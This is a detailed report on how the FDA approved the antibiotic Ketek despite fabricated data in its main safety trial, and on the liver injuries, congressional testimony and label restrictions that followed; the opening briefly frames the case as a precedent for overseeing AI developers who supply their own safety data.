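# The FDA's approval of Ketek despite trial fraud, and its use as a precedent for AI oversight

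## How the FDA reviewed Ketek, and the liver injuries that followed

Ketek is the brand name of telithromycin, an antibiotic developed by the French company Aventis, later Sanofi-Aventis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 1 April 2004 for three infections of the lungs and sinuses. By mid-2006, doctors had linked the drug to liver failure and deaths, and reporters and a Senate committee had revealed that the company's largest safety trial contained fabricated data. In 2007, a former FDA reviewer told Congress that agency managers had known of the fraud before the approval. The FDA replied that it had discarded the trial and approved the drug on other evidence. The case is relevant to AI governance because an AI regulator, like the FDA, would probably depend on safety data from the company under review.

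In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has judged the evidence for it, and most of that evidence comes from the company. The company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, designs and pays for the trials and reports the results in a new drug application. FDA reviewers check and reanalyse the data, but they rarely have anyone else's data to compare it with.

For a large trial, the sponsor usually hires a contract research organization, a firm that runs the trial and monitors the doctors who enrol patients. An institutional review board must approve research on people and oversee their safety. In Study 3014, Ketek's main safety trial, the sponsor paid both PPD, the contract research organization, and Copernicus, the review board. The FDA's Division of Scientific Investigations inspects a sample of trial sites and advises whether reviewers can trust their data, and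 its Office of Criminal Investigations looks into suspected crimes, including trial fraud. On hard cases, the agency also asks an advisory committee of outside experts to vote, though it doesn't have to follow the vote. At the time of the Ketek review, the FDA could also issue an approvable letter, which neither approved nor rejected a drug but listed conditions the sponsor had to meet before approval.

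Much of what the public knows about the review comes from David Ross, an infectious disease specialist who spent ten years at the FDA. He worked through the data as Ketek's primary safety reviewer, then led the team of safety reviewers in the second round. His testimony and written answers appear in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Adequacy of FDA to Assure the Safety of the Nation's Drug Supply* (2007), the record of two hearings. The agency's account comes from *Statement of Andrew C. von Eschenbach, M.D.* (2007), which von Eschenbach gave as FDA commissioner to the same subcommittee five weeks after Ross testified.

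### One liver injury among 3,000 patients

On 28 February 2000, Aventis applied for approval of telithromycin (Ketek) to treat pneumonia caught outside hospital, acute sinusitis, flare-ups of chronic bronchitis, and pharyngitis. The drug was the first of the ketolides, a class closely related to older macrolide antibiotics such as erythromycin and azithromycin, and it worked against some bacteria that had become resistant to other drugs. Von Eschenbach emphasized this because resistance does more damage when doctors have few antibiotics to choose from.

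One of the roughly 3,000 patients in the original trials developed severe liver damage while taking Ketek. In written answers to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Ross said this single case so alarmed the reviewers partly because the damage closely resembled the damage from trovafloxacin (Trovan). That antibiotic had almost disappeared from the market a few years earlier, after dozens of deaths from liver failure.

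By the statisticians' rule of three, a trial needs about 3N patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes 1 patient in N. Each patient escapes the side effect with probability 1 − 1/N, so the chance that all 3N escape is $(1-1/N)^{3N}$, which is close to $e^{-3}$, or 5%. With 3,000 patients, N is 1,000, and Ross inferred that the true rate of severe damage might be as high as 1 in 1,000. If anything, that figure was slightly low, because the rule strictly applies only to a trial with no cases. After one case in 3,000 patients, a 90% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 58,000 to about 1 in 630.

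Nobody could tell from one patient where in that range Ketek's risk lay. American doctors write roughly 100 million antibiotic prescriptions a year for respiratory infections. Ross estimated that if Ketek took a tenth of that market, a rate of 1 case in 1,000 would mean 10,000 cases of severe liver damage a year and perhaps thousands of deaths. At the low end of the range, the same sales would produce fewer than 200 cases. Ketek also did not seem to have any dramatic life-saving effect that would offset the risk.

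### Three rounds of review

Ross put these concerns to an advisory committee in April 2001. He testified that its members were worried enough to require a large safety study before any approval. According to von Eschenbach, however, the committee recommended approval for pneumonia and asked for more data on sinusitis and bronchitis and on the drug's safety in the broad population. The accounts are closer than they seem, because an advisory committee cannot require anything, so any requirement had to come from the FDA. By its own account, the agency was stricter than its advisers. Instead of approving Ketek for pneumonia at once, it sent an approvable letter in June 2001 asking for more information. The European Union approved the drug the following month.

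The sponsor responded in late July 2002 with several smaller studies and Study 3014, a trial of about 24,000 patients at about 1,800 sites meant to detect harm to the liver, heart and eyes. On 8 January 2003 the advisory committee, which had not been told that inspectors had found signs of fraud in the trial, voted that Ketek was safe and effective. The FDA again withheld approval, and its second approvable letter, of 23 January, cited unresolved questions about Study 3014 and incomplete safety reports from countries where Ketek was already on sale. The sponsor answered in October 2003, and on 1 April 2004 the FDA approved the drug for pneumonia, sinusitis and bronchitis. The agency later said it had relied on trials other than Study 3014 and on the foreign safety reports. Von Eschenbach cited the three rounds of review as proof that the agency had not rushed.

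### Liver failure after approval

Doctors adopted Ketek quickly. Within two years of approval, it had overtaken clarithromycin, an established macrolide, in insurance records that Gleason and colleagues studied in 2007. *Telithromycin* (2017), an entry in LiverTox, the US government's reference work on drug-induced liver injury, reports this finding.

In February 2005, seven months after the launch, the FDA received its first report of a death from liver failure, in an otherwise healthy young man. Ross thought that one report so early probably meant there were other cases, because most harms go unreported. The agency began a first-year safety review the next month and found the same death, but von Eschenbach said it was not clear that this went beyond what the agency had seen before approval. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2008), in *Risk of Hepatotoxicity Associated with the Use of Telithromycin*,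 later applied data-mining methods to the FDA's database of post-marketing reports, which are mostly voluntary reports of harm from drugs already on sale. They found an excess of liver reports for Ketek by the first quarter of 2005. Because such methods also raise false alarms, this is evidence that the FDA missed a warning, but not proof that it should have acted.

The liver injuries drew wider attention after three cases at one medical center. *Severe hepatotoxicity of telithromycin* (Clay, Hanson and colleagues, 2006) described two men and a woman, previously healthy and on no other prescription drugs, who developed severe liver injury within days of starting Ketek. One recovered, one needed a transplant and one died. The FDA already had reports of all three, but von Eschenbach said they had too little detail to support a conclusion. The agency issued a public advisory on 20 January 2006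 and began reviewing every liver case. Routine trial data had shown little sign of the problem. Liver enzymes rise temporarily in 1% to 2% of patients on telithromycin, but LiverTox reports about the same rate for comparison drugs.

By April 2006 the agency had reports of 12 cases of liver failure and 23 cases of other acute liver injury, with four deaths, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek* (2008). In May the FDA's drug safety office calculated the number of liver failure reports per prescription for Ketek and for other antibiotics. Ross passed the results to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

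| Antibiotic | Reports of acute liver failure per 10 million prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Levofloxacin | 2.1 |
| Azithromycin | 3.7 |
| Clarithromycin | 4.2 |
| Moxifloxacin | 6.6 |
| Telithromycin (Ketek) | 23 |
| Trovafloxacin | 58 |

That same month John Jenkins, director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Ketek's liver problems looked "not all that different" from those of similar antibiotics. Ross disagreed because he did not think 23 was close to 6.6.

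These figures count only reported cases, and doctors report only a fraction of the harm they see. That fraction probably differed between drugs, which makes the comparison less reliable, because Ketek was new and the FDA's own advisory had drawn attention to its liver risk three months before the count closed. Ketek's rate is also subject to chance, since it is based on only 12 cases in about 5.3 million prescriptions. Its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 40 reports per 10 million, which is still above moxifloxacin's 6.6. Ross answered the doubts about reporting by arguing that a gap of more than threefold generally reflects a real difference between drugs. His argument is more persuasive for levofloxacin, where Ketek's rate was 11 times as high, than for moxifloxacin, where it was 3.5 times as high and only just above his threshold.

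Ross also had to guess what share of actual cases doctors report. He assumed one in ten, which gives 230 cases per 10 million prescriptions, or about 1 in 43,000. He compared this with a rate of 1 in 50,000, which a former head of the FDA's drug safety office had described as the usual cut-off for withdrawing a drug or severely limiting its use. His estimate was only slightly above that cut-off. If doctors had reported one case in eight, the ratio Ross used for serious liver injuries as a whole, the estimate would drop to 1 in 54,000, below the cut-off. A French study that Ross cited found that only one liver event in 16 was reported, which would put the rate at 1 in 27,000.

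### What an honest trial could have found

When members of Congress asked Ross whether post-marketing reports were too unreliable to condemn Ketek, he agreed that a randomized trial would be better and added that this had been the point of Study 3014. But even with perfect data, the trial was too small to reliably detect liver failure. Von Eschenbach's statement gives the total of about 24,000 patients but not how many received each treatment. If the split was even, 12,000 took Ketek. If liver failure occurs in 1 patient in 43,000, the chance of no cases among them is $(1-1/43{,}000)^{12{,}000}$, or about 76%, which leaves about a 24% chance of seeing at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the sponsor would have needed about 129,000 patients on Ketek. The trial had about a 45% chance of including at least one case of serious liver injury, a broader category that Ross put at about 1 in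 20,000.

An honest trial would still have been worth running. If Ketek caused severe liver injury in 1 in 1,000 patients, as reviewers feared in 2001, the trial would have produced about a dozen cases. If it found none, it would have ruled out a rate much higher than 1 in 4,000. An honest Study 3014 could therefore have ruled out the reviewers' worst fear, but it would probably have missed the liver failures that doctors began to report after 2004. This counts against the simplest account of Ketek, that honest data would have kept the drug off the market. The FDA was always going to learn most about a harm this rare from the millions of people who took the drug after approval.

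### Narrower uses and the end of sales

On 29 June 2006, the FDA announced a new liver warning on Ketek's label. By then, the sponsor had stopped enrolling patients in five trials of the drug in children as young as six months, according to the medical news site MDedge. Rosemary Johann-Liang, an FDA safety official, had called within the agency for an end to the children's trials, which the Union of Concerned Scientists says had enrolled nearly 4,000 patients. She asked how "one day less of ear pain" could be worth the risk of fatal liver failure in a child.

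Two of the adult uses were for sinus and bronchial infections, most of which clear up without treatment. John Powers, formerly the FDA's lead medical officer for antimicrobial drug development, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that antibiotics had shown no benefit in 12 of 17 placebo-controlled trials in sinus infections and 9 of 14 in bronchial infections. Sponsors had won approval for these uses with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an old one by more than a set margin. Because the old drug may do nothing for these infections, passing such a trial is weak evidence that the new one works. Even a very small risk of liver failure is hard to defend when the benefit is so small, though in pneumonia the benefit of antibiotics is clear.

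Two advisory committees met jointly on 14 and 15 December 2006 and advised that Ketek's benefits outweighed its risks only in pneumonia. On 12 February 2007, the day before Ross testified, the FDA removed sinusitis and bronchitis from the drug's approved uses. It also added a boxed warning, its strongest kind, against giving Ketek to people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. In March, Sanofi-Aventis (2007) wrote to remind doctors of the liver warning that patients with signs of hepatitis had to stop the drug and seek medical help immediately. The loss of the two uses left Ketek with little of its market. In the insurance records that Gleason and colleagues analysed, pneumonia accounted for 4% of prescriptions, and nearly half were for uses the FDA had never approved.

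Later research confirmed that Ketek can severely injure the liver, and LiverTox gives it the top score for likelihood as a cause of liver injury. In the most careful case review, Brinker and colleagues (2009) examined 42 reports made to the FDA from 2004 to 2006 and judged the drug a probable or very likely cause in 26 and a possible cause in 16.

It is less clear how much more dangerous Ketek was than its rivals, partly because authors counted in different units. Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist, estimated in 2006 that Ketek caused 167 cases of liver failure per million person-years of use, a higher rate than trovafloxacin's. That is about 23 cases per 10 million five-day courses, so it seems to be the FDA's reporting rate in another unit. Which of the two drugs looks worse depends on whether one counts days of use or prescriptions. Shlaes and Moellering (2008) put severe liver injury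 at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 patients, well below Ross's 1 in 20,000. But the uncorrected rate of serious reports was already about 1 in 150,000, and most of the disagreement is over whether to multiply that rate to account for unreported cases.

Studies that did not depend on voluntary reports mostly found smaller differences. Gagne and colleagues (2012) compared 106,658 new users of Ketek with a similar number of azithromycin users and found 23 cases of hepatitis in the Ketek group and 18 in the azithromycin group. Kaye and colleagues (2014) found no significant rise in hospital admissions for liver injury with Ketek, though they did find one with levofloxacin and with plain amoxicillin. These results are evidence against a large excess of ordinary liver injury. They are much weaker evidence about liver failure, since at Ross's rate even Gagne's group of Ketek users would have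 had only two or three cases. A national registry of drug-induced liver injury suggests a higher risk with Ketek than with azithromycin: five of its first 300 cases involved Ketek and three involved azithromycin, which was far more widely used.

The company took Ketek off the market itself. FindLaw, a legal information site, dates the end of US sales to 2016, although LiverTox still described the drug as available in August 2017. Vallerand and Sanoski (2026), in *Telithromycin*, list it as no longer available in the United States. *Analyzing the Mechanisms Behind Macrolide Antibiotic-Induced Liver Injury* attributes the US withdrawal to the liver injuries and the restrictions that followed. But according to Prescrire's *Telithromycin (Ketek°)*, the company gave an economic reason when it stopped sales worldwide in early 2018. The European Medicines Agency's *Ketek* likewise records that the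 company asked to end the drug's European authorisation for commercial reasons. The authorisation lapsed on 7 June 2019. Both explanations may well be true, since the safety restrictions had taken away most of the drug's customers.

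## The company's safety trial and the fraud found in it

Aventis designed Study 3014 to meet the terms of the FDA's first approvable letter. The agency wanted a randomized trial with at least 35% of patients aged 50 or over, few exclusions for taking other medicines, and attention to harm to the liver, heart, eyes and blood vessels. The Senate Committee on Finance (2006), which investigated the approval, quoted these terms in a letter to von Eschenbach.

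Doctors in ordinary practices randomly assigned patients to Ketek or to amoxicillin-clavulanate (Augmentin), a common antibiotic. Treatment lasted 5 or 10 days, and follow-up lasted about a month. The trial was open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. Doctors used their own judgement to decide who had pneumonia, sinusitis or bronchitis. They enrolled about 24,000 patients in just over three months, from 19 October 2001 to 29 January 2002. Enrollment began two days after Aventis formally submitted the protocol (the trial's plan) to the FDA.

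Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator, told a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing on 12 February 2008 how the doctors earned their fees (*Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*, 2008). To enrol a patient, a doctor phoned an automated system that assigned the drug. When the doctor hung up, the system sent the accounts department a request to pay another $400. Loveland considered $400 very low for a trial, but it was good money for a phone call of about a minute.

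Randomization should have made the comparison between the drugs fair, and the loose entry rules should have brought in the older and sicker patients who take antibiotics in everyday life. Both advantages depend on real patients taking the assigned drug and reporting what happens to them. In an open-label trial, a doctor's opinion of the new drug can affect which complaints get recorded. Blood tests partly guard against this, but only if the blood comes from the right patient.

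Invented patients add to the number of people apparently unharmed by either drug, which makes a dangerous drug look safer and more like the drug it is compared with. With 12,000 real patients on Ketek, the trial would have had only a 5% chance of missing an injury that affects 1 in 4,000. If half of those patients were invented, that chance would rise to 22%.

The design also made the practices hard to supervise. Loveland told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that companies usually run large, simple safety trials after approval, when they do not have to meet "good clinical practice", the standard for consent, records and supervision. Aventis ran this kind of trial before approval, when the standard did apply, and many of its doctors had little research experience. Paul Chew, president of US research and development at Sanofi-Aventis, said monitors visited about 58% of the practices,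 including nearly all of those with 15 or more patients. But most visits came after the patients had finished treatment, too late to prevent mistakes.

### The practice in Gadsden, Alabama

Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a solo practitioner in Gadsden, had never taken part in an FDA-regulated study. Between November 2001 and January 2002 she enrolled 407 patients, more than any other doctor and eight times the protocol's recommended maximum of 50. Another practice in the same town enrolled 12. At $400 per patient, her enrollments were worth $162,800 in payments.

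An FDA inspector spent several days with her in October 2002 and referred the case to the Office of Criminal Investigations. According to the FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceedings and Opportunity to Explain* (2006), criminal investigators gathered evidence that over 200 of the 407 patients had not taken part and that one, patient 26, did not exist. Robert West, the agent who led the case, testified that some of the others listed as patients were drug company sales representatives, who told him they had lent her their names to keep her business.

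A grand jury indicted Kirkman-Campbell on 21 counts in August 2003. The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2007) lists the charges, which included passing off one person's blood as another's and reporting follow-up visits that never happened. In October 2003 she pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud, which involved an invented patient. On 24 March 2004 a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison, fined her about $557,000 and ordered her to pay Aventis about $926,000 in restitution.

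Her plea settled the whole indictment, so no court tested the evidence about the other 200 patients. This allowed Chew to tell the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that, from his reading of the criminal documents, she had made up only one patient entirely. That accurately describes her conviction but matters little for the safety data, because a real person who never took Ketek provides no evidence about its effects. Chew also admitted that he did not know how many of her patients had received the drug, since Aventis had never spoken to them.

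Ann Marie Cisneros, who monitored the practice for PPD in February 2002, gave Congress a fuller account. Some warning signs were visible before she arrived. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled as many as 30 patients in a day and had enrolled some patients when her office was closed, and not one patient had dropped out or missed follow-up. Cisneros then reviewed about 50 patient files and found a discrepancy in every consent form. Someone other than the patient seemed to have initialed most of them, and she considered one a blatant forgery. She also overheard Kirkman-Campbell tell an Aventis manager on the phone that Cisneros could stay in exchange for more studies from the company.

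The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) to Sanofi-Aventis supports much of this with the companies' own records. PPD's log, for example, showed many days on which Kirkman-Campbell enrolled 10 to 15 or more patients, each within about a minute of the last. PPD had also told Aventis that most of these enrolments took place while the office was closed for lunch.

Cisneros had weaker grounds for two other claims. Because Kirkman-Campbell later worked on another Aventis trial, Cisneros inferred that the company had agreed to the bargain. Chew confirmed that Kirkman-Campbell had joined an insulin trial but said that, as far as he knew, she was recruited independently of the Ketek team. Cisneros also testified that the same Aventis manager had coached Kirkman-Campbell on explaining away irregularities to the FDA, but she had heard this only from a former colleague. West described an e-mail in which Kirkman-Campbell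 thanked Aventis for helping her respond to the inspection, but this does not show that the company helped her mislead anyone.

The FDA was slow to keep her out of research. It can disqualify doctors from receiving experimental drugs and, by a separate procedure, debar people from working for companies that seek drug approvals. It began to disqualify her only in May 2006, more than two years after her sentence, although she had written that January that she was withdrawing from research. By May it had already disqualified another of the trial's doctors, Jeffrey McLeod. A phone conference followed in April 2007. She did not sign the draft agreement that came next, and there was a dispute over whether her prison allowed her to see a lawyer.

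On 21 December 2007 the FDA was still offering her a hearing. It had not debarred her when the House Committee on Energy and Commerce met two months later, and members complained that she could still legally take part in trials while in federal prison. Republican staff had found that the FDA took an average of 38 months after a conviction to begin debarment. These delays could affect other trials because PPD and other contractors used the FDA's lists to screen doctors.

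### From one practice to the whole trial

Kirkman-Campbell's patients made up only about 1.7% of the trial, so the simplest remedy would have been to remove them. According to the Senate Committee on Finance, the Division of Scientific Investigations looked at the three largest sites and in January 2003 advised reviewers to consider excluding some data from one and to use none from another until investigators had resolved the open questions.

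The second-largest site had also broken the protocol by enrolling clinic staff and patients who did not qualify. It had no initial liver tests for more than two dozen patients, about a tenth of its total, although the trial was meant to detect liver damage. Seventy-two sites had exceeded the recommended maximum of 50 patients, and 30 of those had enrolled more than 80. Together, the 72 sites must have supplied at least 4,500 patients, nearly a fifth of the trial.

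According to Ross, the FDA inspected ten sites, found serious problems at all of them and referred four for criminal investigation. The FDA later wrote that it had inspected eight sites to check their data and judged the data from four unreliable. The two counts may cover different kinds of inspection. Ross's claim that every inspected site had serious problems may also be too strong, because an FDA team leader wrote in January 2003 that the third-largest site had no significant violations of good clinical practice.

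On 25 March 2004, the day after Kirkman-Campbell's sentencing, the Division of Scientific Investigations concluded in a memorandum that reviewers could not rely on the trial as a whole. FDA inspectors had seen fewer than 1% of the sites, and the agency depended on Aventis and PPD to catch serious problems at the rest. Monitors had reported obvious warning signs at Gadsden, yet Aventis had still submitted the data. Since the company's checks had failed to keep out the trial's most conspicuous site, reviewers had little reason to trust them at smaller sites the FDA had not inspected.

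Chew told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the largest sites were not a random sample, because doctors who cheat for money are likely to enrol many patients. He was right that problems at these sites are weak evidence about the typical site. But reviewers needed evidence that the other sites were sound, and Aventis had little. It had audited only ten sites, all of them large, and found significant problems at every one. A manager told Loveland that the company knew of 18 doctors with significant violations.

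### What the company, the contractor and the review board knew

PPD's monitors first visited Kirkman-Campbell on 29 November 2001, when she had enrolled 65 patients. They found that her study coordinator was dating consent forms that patients should have dated themselves. By the time an Aventis auditor arrived on 17 January 2002, she had enrolled 327. Loveland said it was the auditor's first such trip and that he spent nearly all of it on consent forms. Even so, the auditor noted that the staff did not know the definition of a serious adverse event. Enrolment ended less than two weeks later.

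PPD found more problems in February and early March. Blood results from different patients were so alike that its staff suspected the medical practice had divided single samples among several patients. The practice had also reported no adverse events for its first 360 patients. Even if only 1 patient in 20 had any side effect or other complaint, the chance that none of the 360 would have one is $0.95^{360}$, or about 1 in 100 million.

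PPD raised its concerns with Aventis in a conference call on 4 March 2002, and Aventis gave two of them to a statistician. He could not decide how alike two blood results had to be to count as "similar", so he compared how much results varied within each day at Kirkman-Campbell's practice and at the next two largest sites. Her results were more uniform than expected, but so were those at one of the other sites, and he concluded that a "systematic pattern" at hers was unlikely. The FDA pointed out that both sites might have had the same problem, and it found no evidence that Aventis had looked into this.

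He also examined the enrolment records and checked whether too many birth dates ended in 0 or 5, as invented dates tend to, but found no excess. That test might have detected invented patients, but it could not detect Kirkman-Campbell's usual method, which was to use real people's details.

PPD had reported in February that one patient's signature seemed to be in the study coordinator's handwriting. Aventis did not follow this up until October, just before the FDA's inspection. Its auditors then compared the signature with one in the patient's medical record and decided it was not forged, partly because the two looked so different that nobody seemed to have tried to copy the original.

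Aventis dealt with most of the other faults through "memos to file", notes that recorded an error after the fact. The doctor's practice accumulated more than 125 of them. At least 89 came from one visit in April 2002, after every patient had finished the study. An Aventis manager told the FDA that the memos were meant to train the doctor, but conceded that there wasn't much value in training her by then.

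In June a PPD employee warned that sites kept changing their accounts of whether patients had consented and which drug they had taken. The Aventis project manager replied that it was "too late to change anything in the database", according to an e-mail read to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Aventis submitted the trial to the FDA the following month.

PPD found problems in the trial but had less success getting anyone to act on them. Fred Eshelman, its chief executive, said its contract left communication with regulators to Aventis, though he accepted that PPD could still have called the FDA. PPD had called the agency once, anonymously, to ask for guidance about McLeod, who had no written consent for 30 patients, but it received no answer. Cisneros testified that after she left the company, PPD's lawyers twice reminded her of her confidentiality agreement. They advised her not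 to speak to the FDA without Aventis's approval and PPD's lawyers present.

Cisneros had also phoned Copernicus during her February visit, because a review board can contact patients directly. She recalled offering the names and phone numbers of patients she thought were fraudulent. She believed that she had spoken to the president, Sharon Hill Price, and that Price preferred to wait and see what Aventis did. Price told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that she never took such a call, and Copernicus at first found no record of one. In January 2008 Copernicus found another employee's note of the call, dated 21 February 2002, which nobody had passed on to the board.

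The note supports Cisneros's account of what worried her, but it does not mention her offer of names or a conversation with Price. Copernicus, which earned $375,000 from the trial, also received 83 memos to file about Kirkman-Campbell's practice three months after it had closed. Copernicus did not read them at the time, because its policy was not to review protocol violations.

Sanofi-Aventis maintained that it learned of the fraud only after submitting the study. In FDAnews' *FDA Criticizes Sanofi-Aventis for Failing to Act on Ketek Trial*, a spokeswoman responded to the warning letter by saying that the company had acted in good faith and that the FDA had not relied on the trial. Chew added that criminal investigators have tools companies usually lack, and that the investigators in this case had been able to talk to patients.

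Aventis had strong reasons to doubt the data in July 2002, though it may well have lacked proof of fraud. Its study director told Loveland that the data would go to the FDA unless the company had reasonable proof of fraud. Loveland told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that this was the wrong test, because the FDA needs reliable data and careless records can be as useless as false ones. Chew conceded that Aventis should have called the FDA and documented the doubtful cases more fully in its final report.

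### No clear duty to report suspected fraud

Loveland could not find a law that clearly required Aventis to report its suspicions. The closest rule, which the FDA later cited, required a sponsor that discovered a doctor breaking the protocol either to correct the problem promptly or to end the doctor's participation and notify the agency. A company that believed its memos had solved the problem could therefore decide that it had nothing to report. Aventis did notify the FDA about two other doctors in June 2002, after they persistently refused to cooperate.

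The FDA did not open a criminal investigation of Aventis until March 2006, although West had pressed for one in 2003. Robert Ekey, the first agent on the case, concluded that key staff had known of serious problems with the data. Loveland, who took over in 2007, agreed that the company should have known of the fraud. But he told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knew the data were false when it submitted them. The company had an answer to each warning, although the answers were poor when taken together.

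The federal prosecutor in New Jersey declined the case for another reason. He wrote that a conviction was highly unlikely because the FDA had not relied on the trial and had approved Ketek despite the investigation of Kirkman-Campbell. The FDA's main defence of its approval had thus become an obstacle to prosecuting the company. Loveland would have liked to bring a lesser charge that required no proof of intent, but that law covered false reports about medical devices, not drugs. The FDA instead sent its warning letter, which carried no penalty, in October 2007, five years after inspecting Kirkman-Campbell's practice.

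In February 2010 the FDA proposed a rule that would have required sponsors to report within 45 days any information that someone had or might have falsified trial data. The proposal remained on the agency's agenda for years without becoming a final rule.

Health plans also sued to recover what they had spent on Ketek, alleging that the company had hidden the drug's dangers. In *Sergeants Benevolent Association v. Sanofi-Aventis* (2015), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for the company because the plans had not shown that the alleged deception caused their losses. Doctors consider many factors when choosing an antibiotic, and some might have prescribed Ketek even if they had known its risks. The court did not decide whether the company had deceived anyone.

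## David Ross's testimony and the FDA's reply

Ross testified under oath to a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 13 February 2007, the day after the FDA withdrew two of Ketek's three approved uses. The subcommittee had subpoenaed him. He had left the FDA for the Department of Veterans Affairs and spoke as a private citizen. He said that senior FDA managers had suppressed evidence of fraud and approved a dangerous drug, and he named six of them. The six included Jenkins; his deputy, Sandra Kweder; Mark Goldberger, the head of the antimicrobial office, who approved Ketek; and Janice Soreth, who ran the division that reviewed it.

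None of the six appeared that day, nor did anyone from the company. Republican members complained that they were hearing only one side. Von Eschenbach answered for the agency on 22 March, but he had joined the FDA after the approval and relied on what his staff told him.

Ross had first-hand knowledge of the first two rounds of review. He was not on the review team for the third, which ended in the approval, but he had clearance to read the company's records on the fraud and read them. His account of that round relied mostly on documents and on what colleagues and investigators told him. He acknowledged that he could only guess at the managers' motives.

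### What the advisory committee did not hear

Before the advisory committee met on 8 January 2003, supervisors told Ross and other reviewers that the committee would not hear about the fraud. Ross said nothing at the meeting because he was sure that the FDA would fire him if he did. He was guessing that he would be fired, but an email Goldberger sent him on 2 January supports his account of the instruction. Goldberger wrote that spending time on these issues with the committee would not be "productive". He wanted the company to concentrate instead on side-effect reports from countries where the FDA trusted the reporting.

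Von Eschenbach defended the silence by saying that the meeting was public and the FDA does not disclose open investigations. He also said the findings were preliminary. Inspectors had visited only three of about 1,800 sites, and managers believed that the serious concerns applied to one. The company had assured managers that no other site had similar problems. The FDA often discards data from a bad site and keeps the rest of a trial.

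The comparison with 1,800 sites is misleading because the FDA had not inspected the other 1,797. Inspectors had found problems at more than one of the three they visited, and several staff who assessed the inspections wanted to look at more sites.

Ross answered the argument about secrecy by saying that the FDA could have closed the meeting. The committee's members had clearance to hear confidential information, and criminal investigators had told him that a closed briefing would not have harmed their case. The FDA did raise the subject in a closed session eight weeks later, on 3 March, while the investigation was still open. By von Eschenbach's account, officials said only that the trial had unresolved inspection issues. This disclosed little, and several members later said they first learned of the problems from a Senate letter in October 2006. But the session shows that the FDA could warn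 the committee about the trial without revealing a criminal case.

The missing information probably affected the vote. Seven members of the advisory committee answered questions from the Senate Committee on Finance (2007), and three of them said they had relied heavily on Study 3014 and given little weight to the foreign reports. Soreth said in December 2006 that the advisory committee had based its judgement "in large measure" on the trial's safety data.

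In June 2007 the FDA added that advisory committees should not generally settle questions of data integrity. Charles Grassley, the senator who led the investigation, replied that he wanted the committee to have complete information, not to settle them. Postponing the meeting would have avoided the problem, as the FDA later accepted. Jenkins told House staff he would expect a postponement if the same facts arose again, and von Eschenbach agreed that waiting would have been preferable.

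The FDA turned Ketek down again two weeks after the vote, then approved it in April 2004 without asking the committee to vote again. The outside experts had endorsed Ketek largely because of a trial that the FDA later discarded, and they never got to judge whether the remaining evidence was good enough.

### Whether the FDA used Study 3014

Ross testified that the FDA had approved Ketek based on a study its own investigators called worthless. The FDA said it had dropped the study. Part of the dispute is about what counts as "using" a study. A regulator can treat a trial as evidence that a drug is safe, search it for signs of harm, or cite it to reassure the public.

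Ross produced no document showing that the FDA had counted the trial as evidence of safety when it approved the drug. His main exhibit was an email of 21 March 2006, in which Kweder wrote that the division "did not completely ignore the data" but had examined the reported side effects for patterns of toxicity. That amounts to searching the trial for harm, which is reasonable even when the data are bad. A serious reaction still deserves attention in a trial with invented patients, although a lack of reactions is little evidence that the drug is safe.

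Ross also said he had heard that criminal investigators asked the FDA's drug center whether it had used the study in its decision, and that the center said yes. This is hearsay, and it doesn't specify what kind of use the center meant. It is also hard to reconcile with the federal prosecutor's later statement that the FDA had not relied on the trial.

Ross was right about the FDA's public reassurances. In its January 2006 advisory about liver injuries, the FDA said that it had looked extensively at the liver risk before approval and that the data included a 25,000-patient study. By then it had known for almost two years that the study was unreliable. The statement was still on the FDA's website when Ross testified. Von Eschenbach conceded that this was an error.

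Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, accused von Eschenbach of testifying inaccurately. Stupak used Kweder's email and the website to dispute the claim that the FDA had dropped the trial, but neither disproves it. His case was stronger against the claim that the concerns applied to only one site, because he had internal emails about data problems at several of the largest sites. Von Eschenbach replied that he had not seen these emails and had prepared his statement from staff briefings. His statement is therefore good evidence of the FDA's official position in 2007 but weaker evidence of what its managers believed in 2003.

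Ross and FDA officials argued the case again in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. Ross set out his charges in "The FDA and the Case of Ketek", and Soreth, Jenkins and other officials defended the approval in "Ketek — The FDA Perspective". The officials said they had consulted the trial only for evidence against the drug.

### Foreign reports in place of a trial

Without Study 3014, the FDA still had several smaller trials and an intensive monitoring study from Germany. But it relied mainly on post-marketing reports from abroad. According to von Eschenbach, these came from 36 countries where patients had used Ketek about 3.7 million times, 2.2 million of them in France and Germany. The safety reviewer examined the reports of deaths and of harm to the liver, heart and eyes.

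The number of users was an advantage. If half of the patients in Study 3014 took Ketek, about 300 times as many people had taken it abroad, so the foreign reports were much more likely to include something as rare as liver failure. Before approval, the reports revealed one danger, that Ketek could make myasthenia gravis worse, and the FDA put a warning about this on the first American label.

Such reports are much less useful for showing that a harm is absent. If foreign doctors had reported liver failure as often as American doctors later did, at 23 reports per 10 million prescriptions, the 3.7 million uses would have produced eight or nine reports. If they had reported it a fifth as often, there would have been one or two, about as many as azithromycin would produce over the same number of uses at its American rate. A reviewer who saw only one or two reports could not tell whether the drug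 was fairly safe or the doctors had failed to report. Ross told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the reports can pick up a signal, but that regulators get into trouble when they treat a lack of reports as proof that nothing is wrong.

Von Eschenbach said that the FDA had taken underreporting into account, and he listed other drugs for which foreign reports had influenced its decisions. He described most of these as cases in which the reports revealed harms that led the FDA to reject a drug or add a warning. These cases are weak precedents for Ketek, because there the FDA used foreign reports mainly as evidence of safety.

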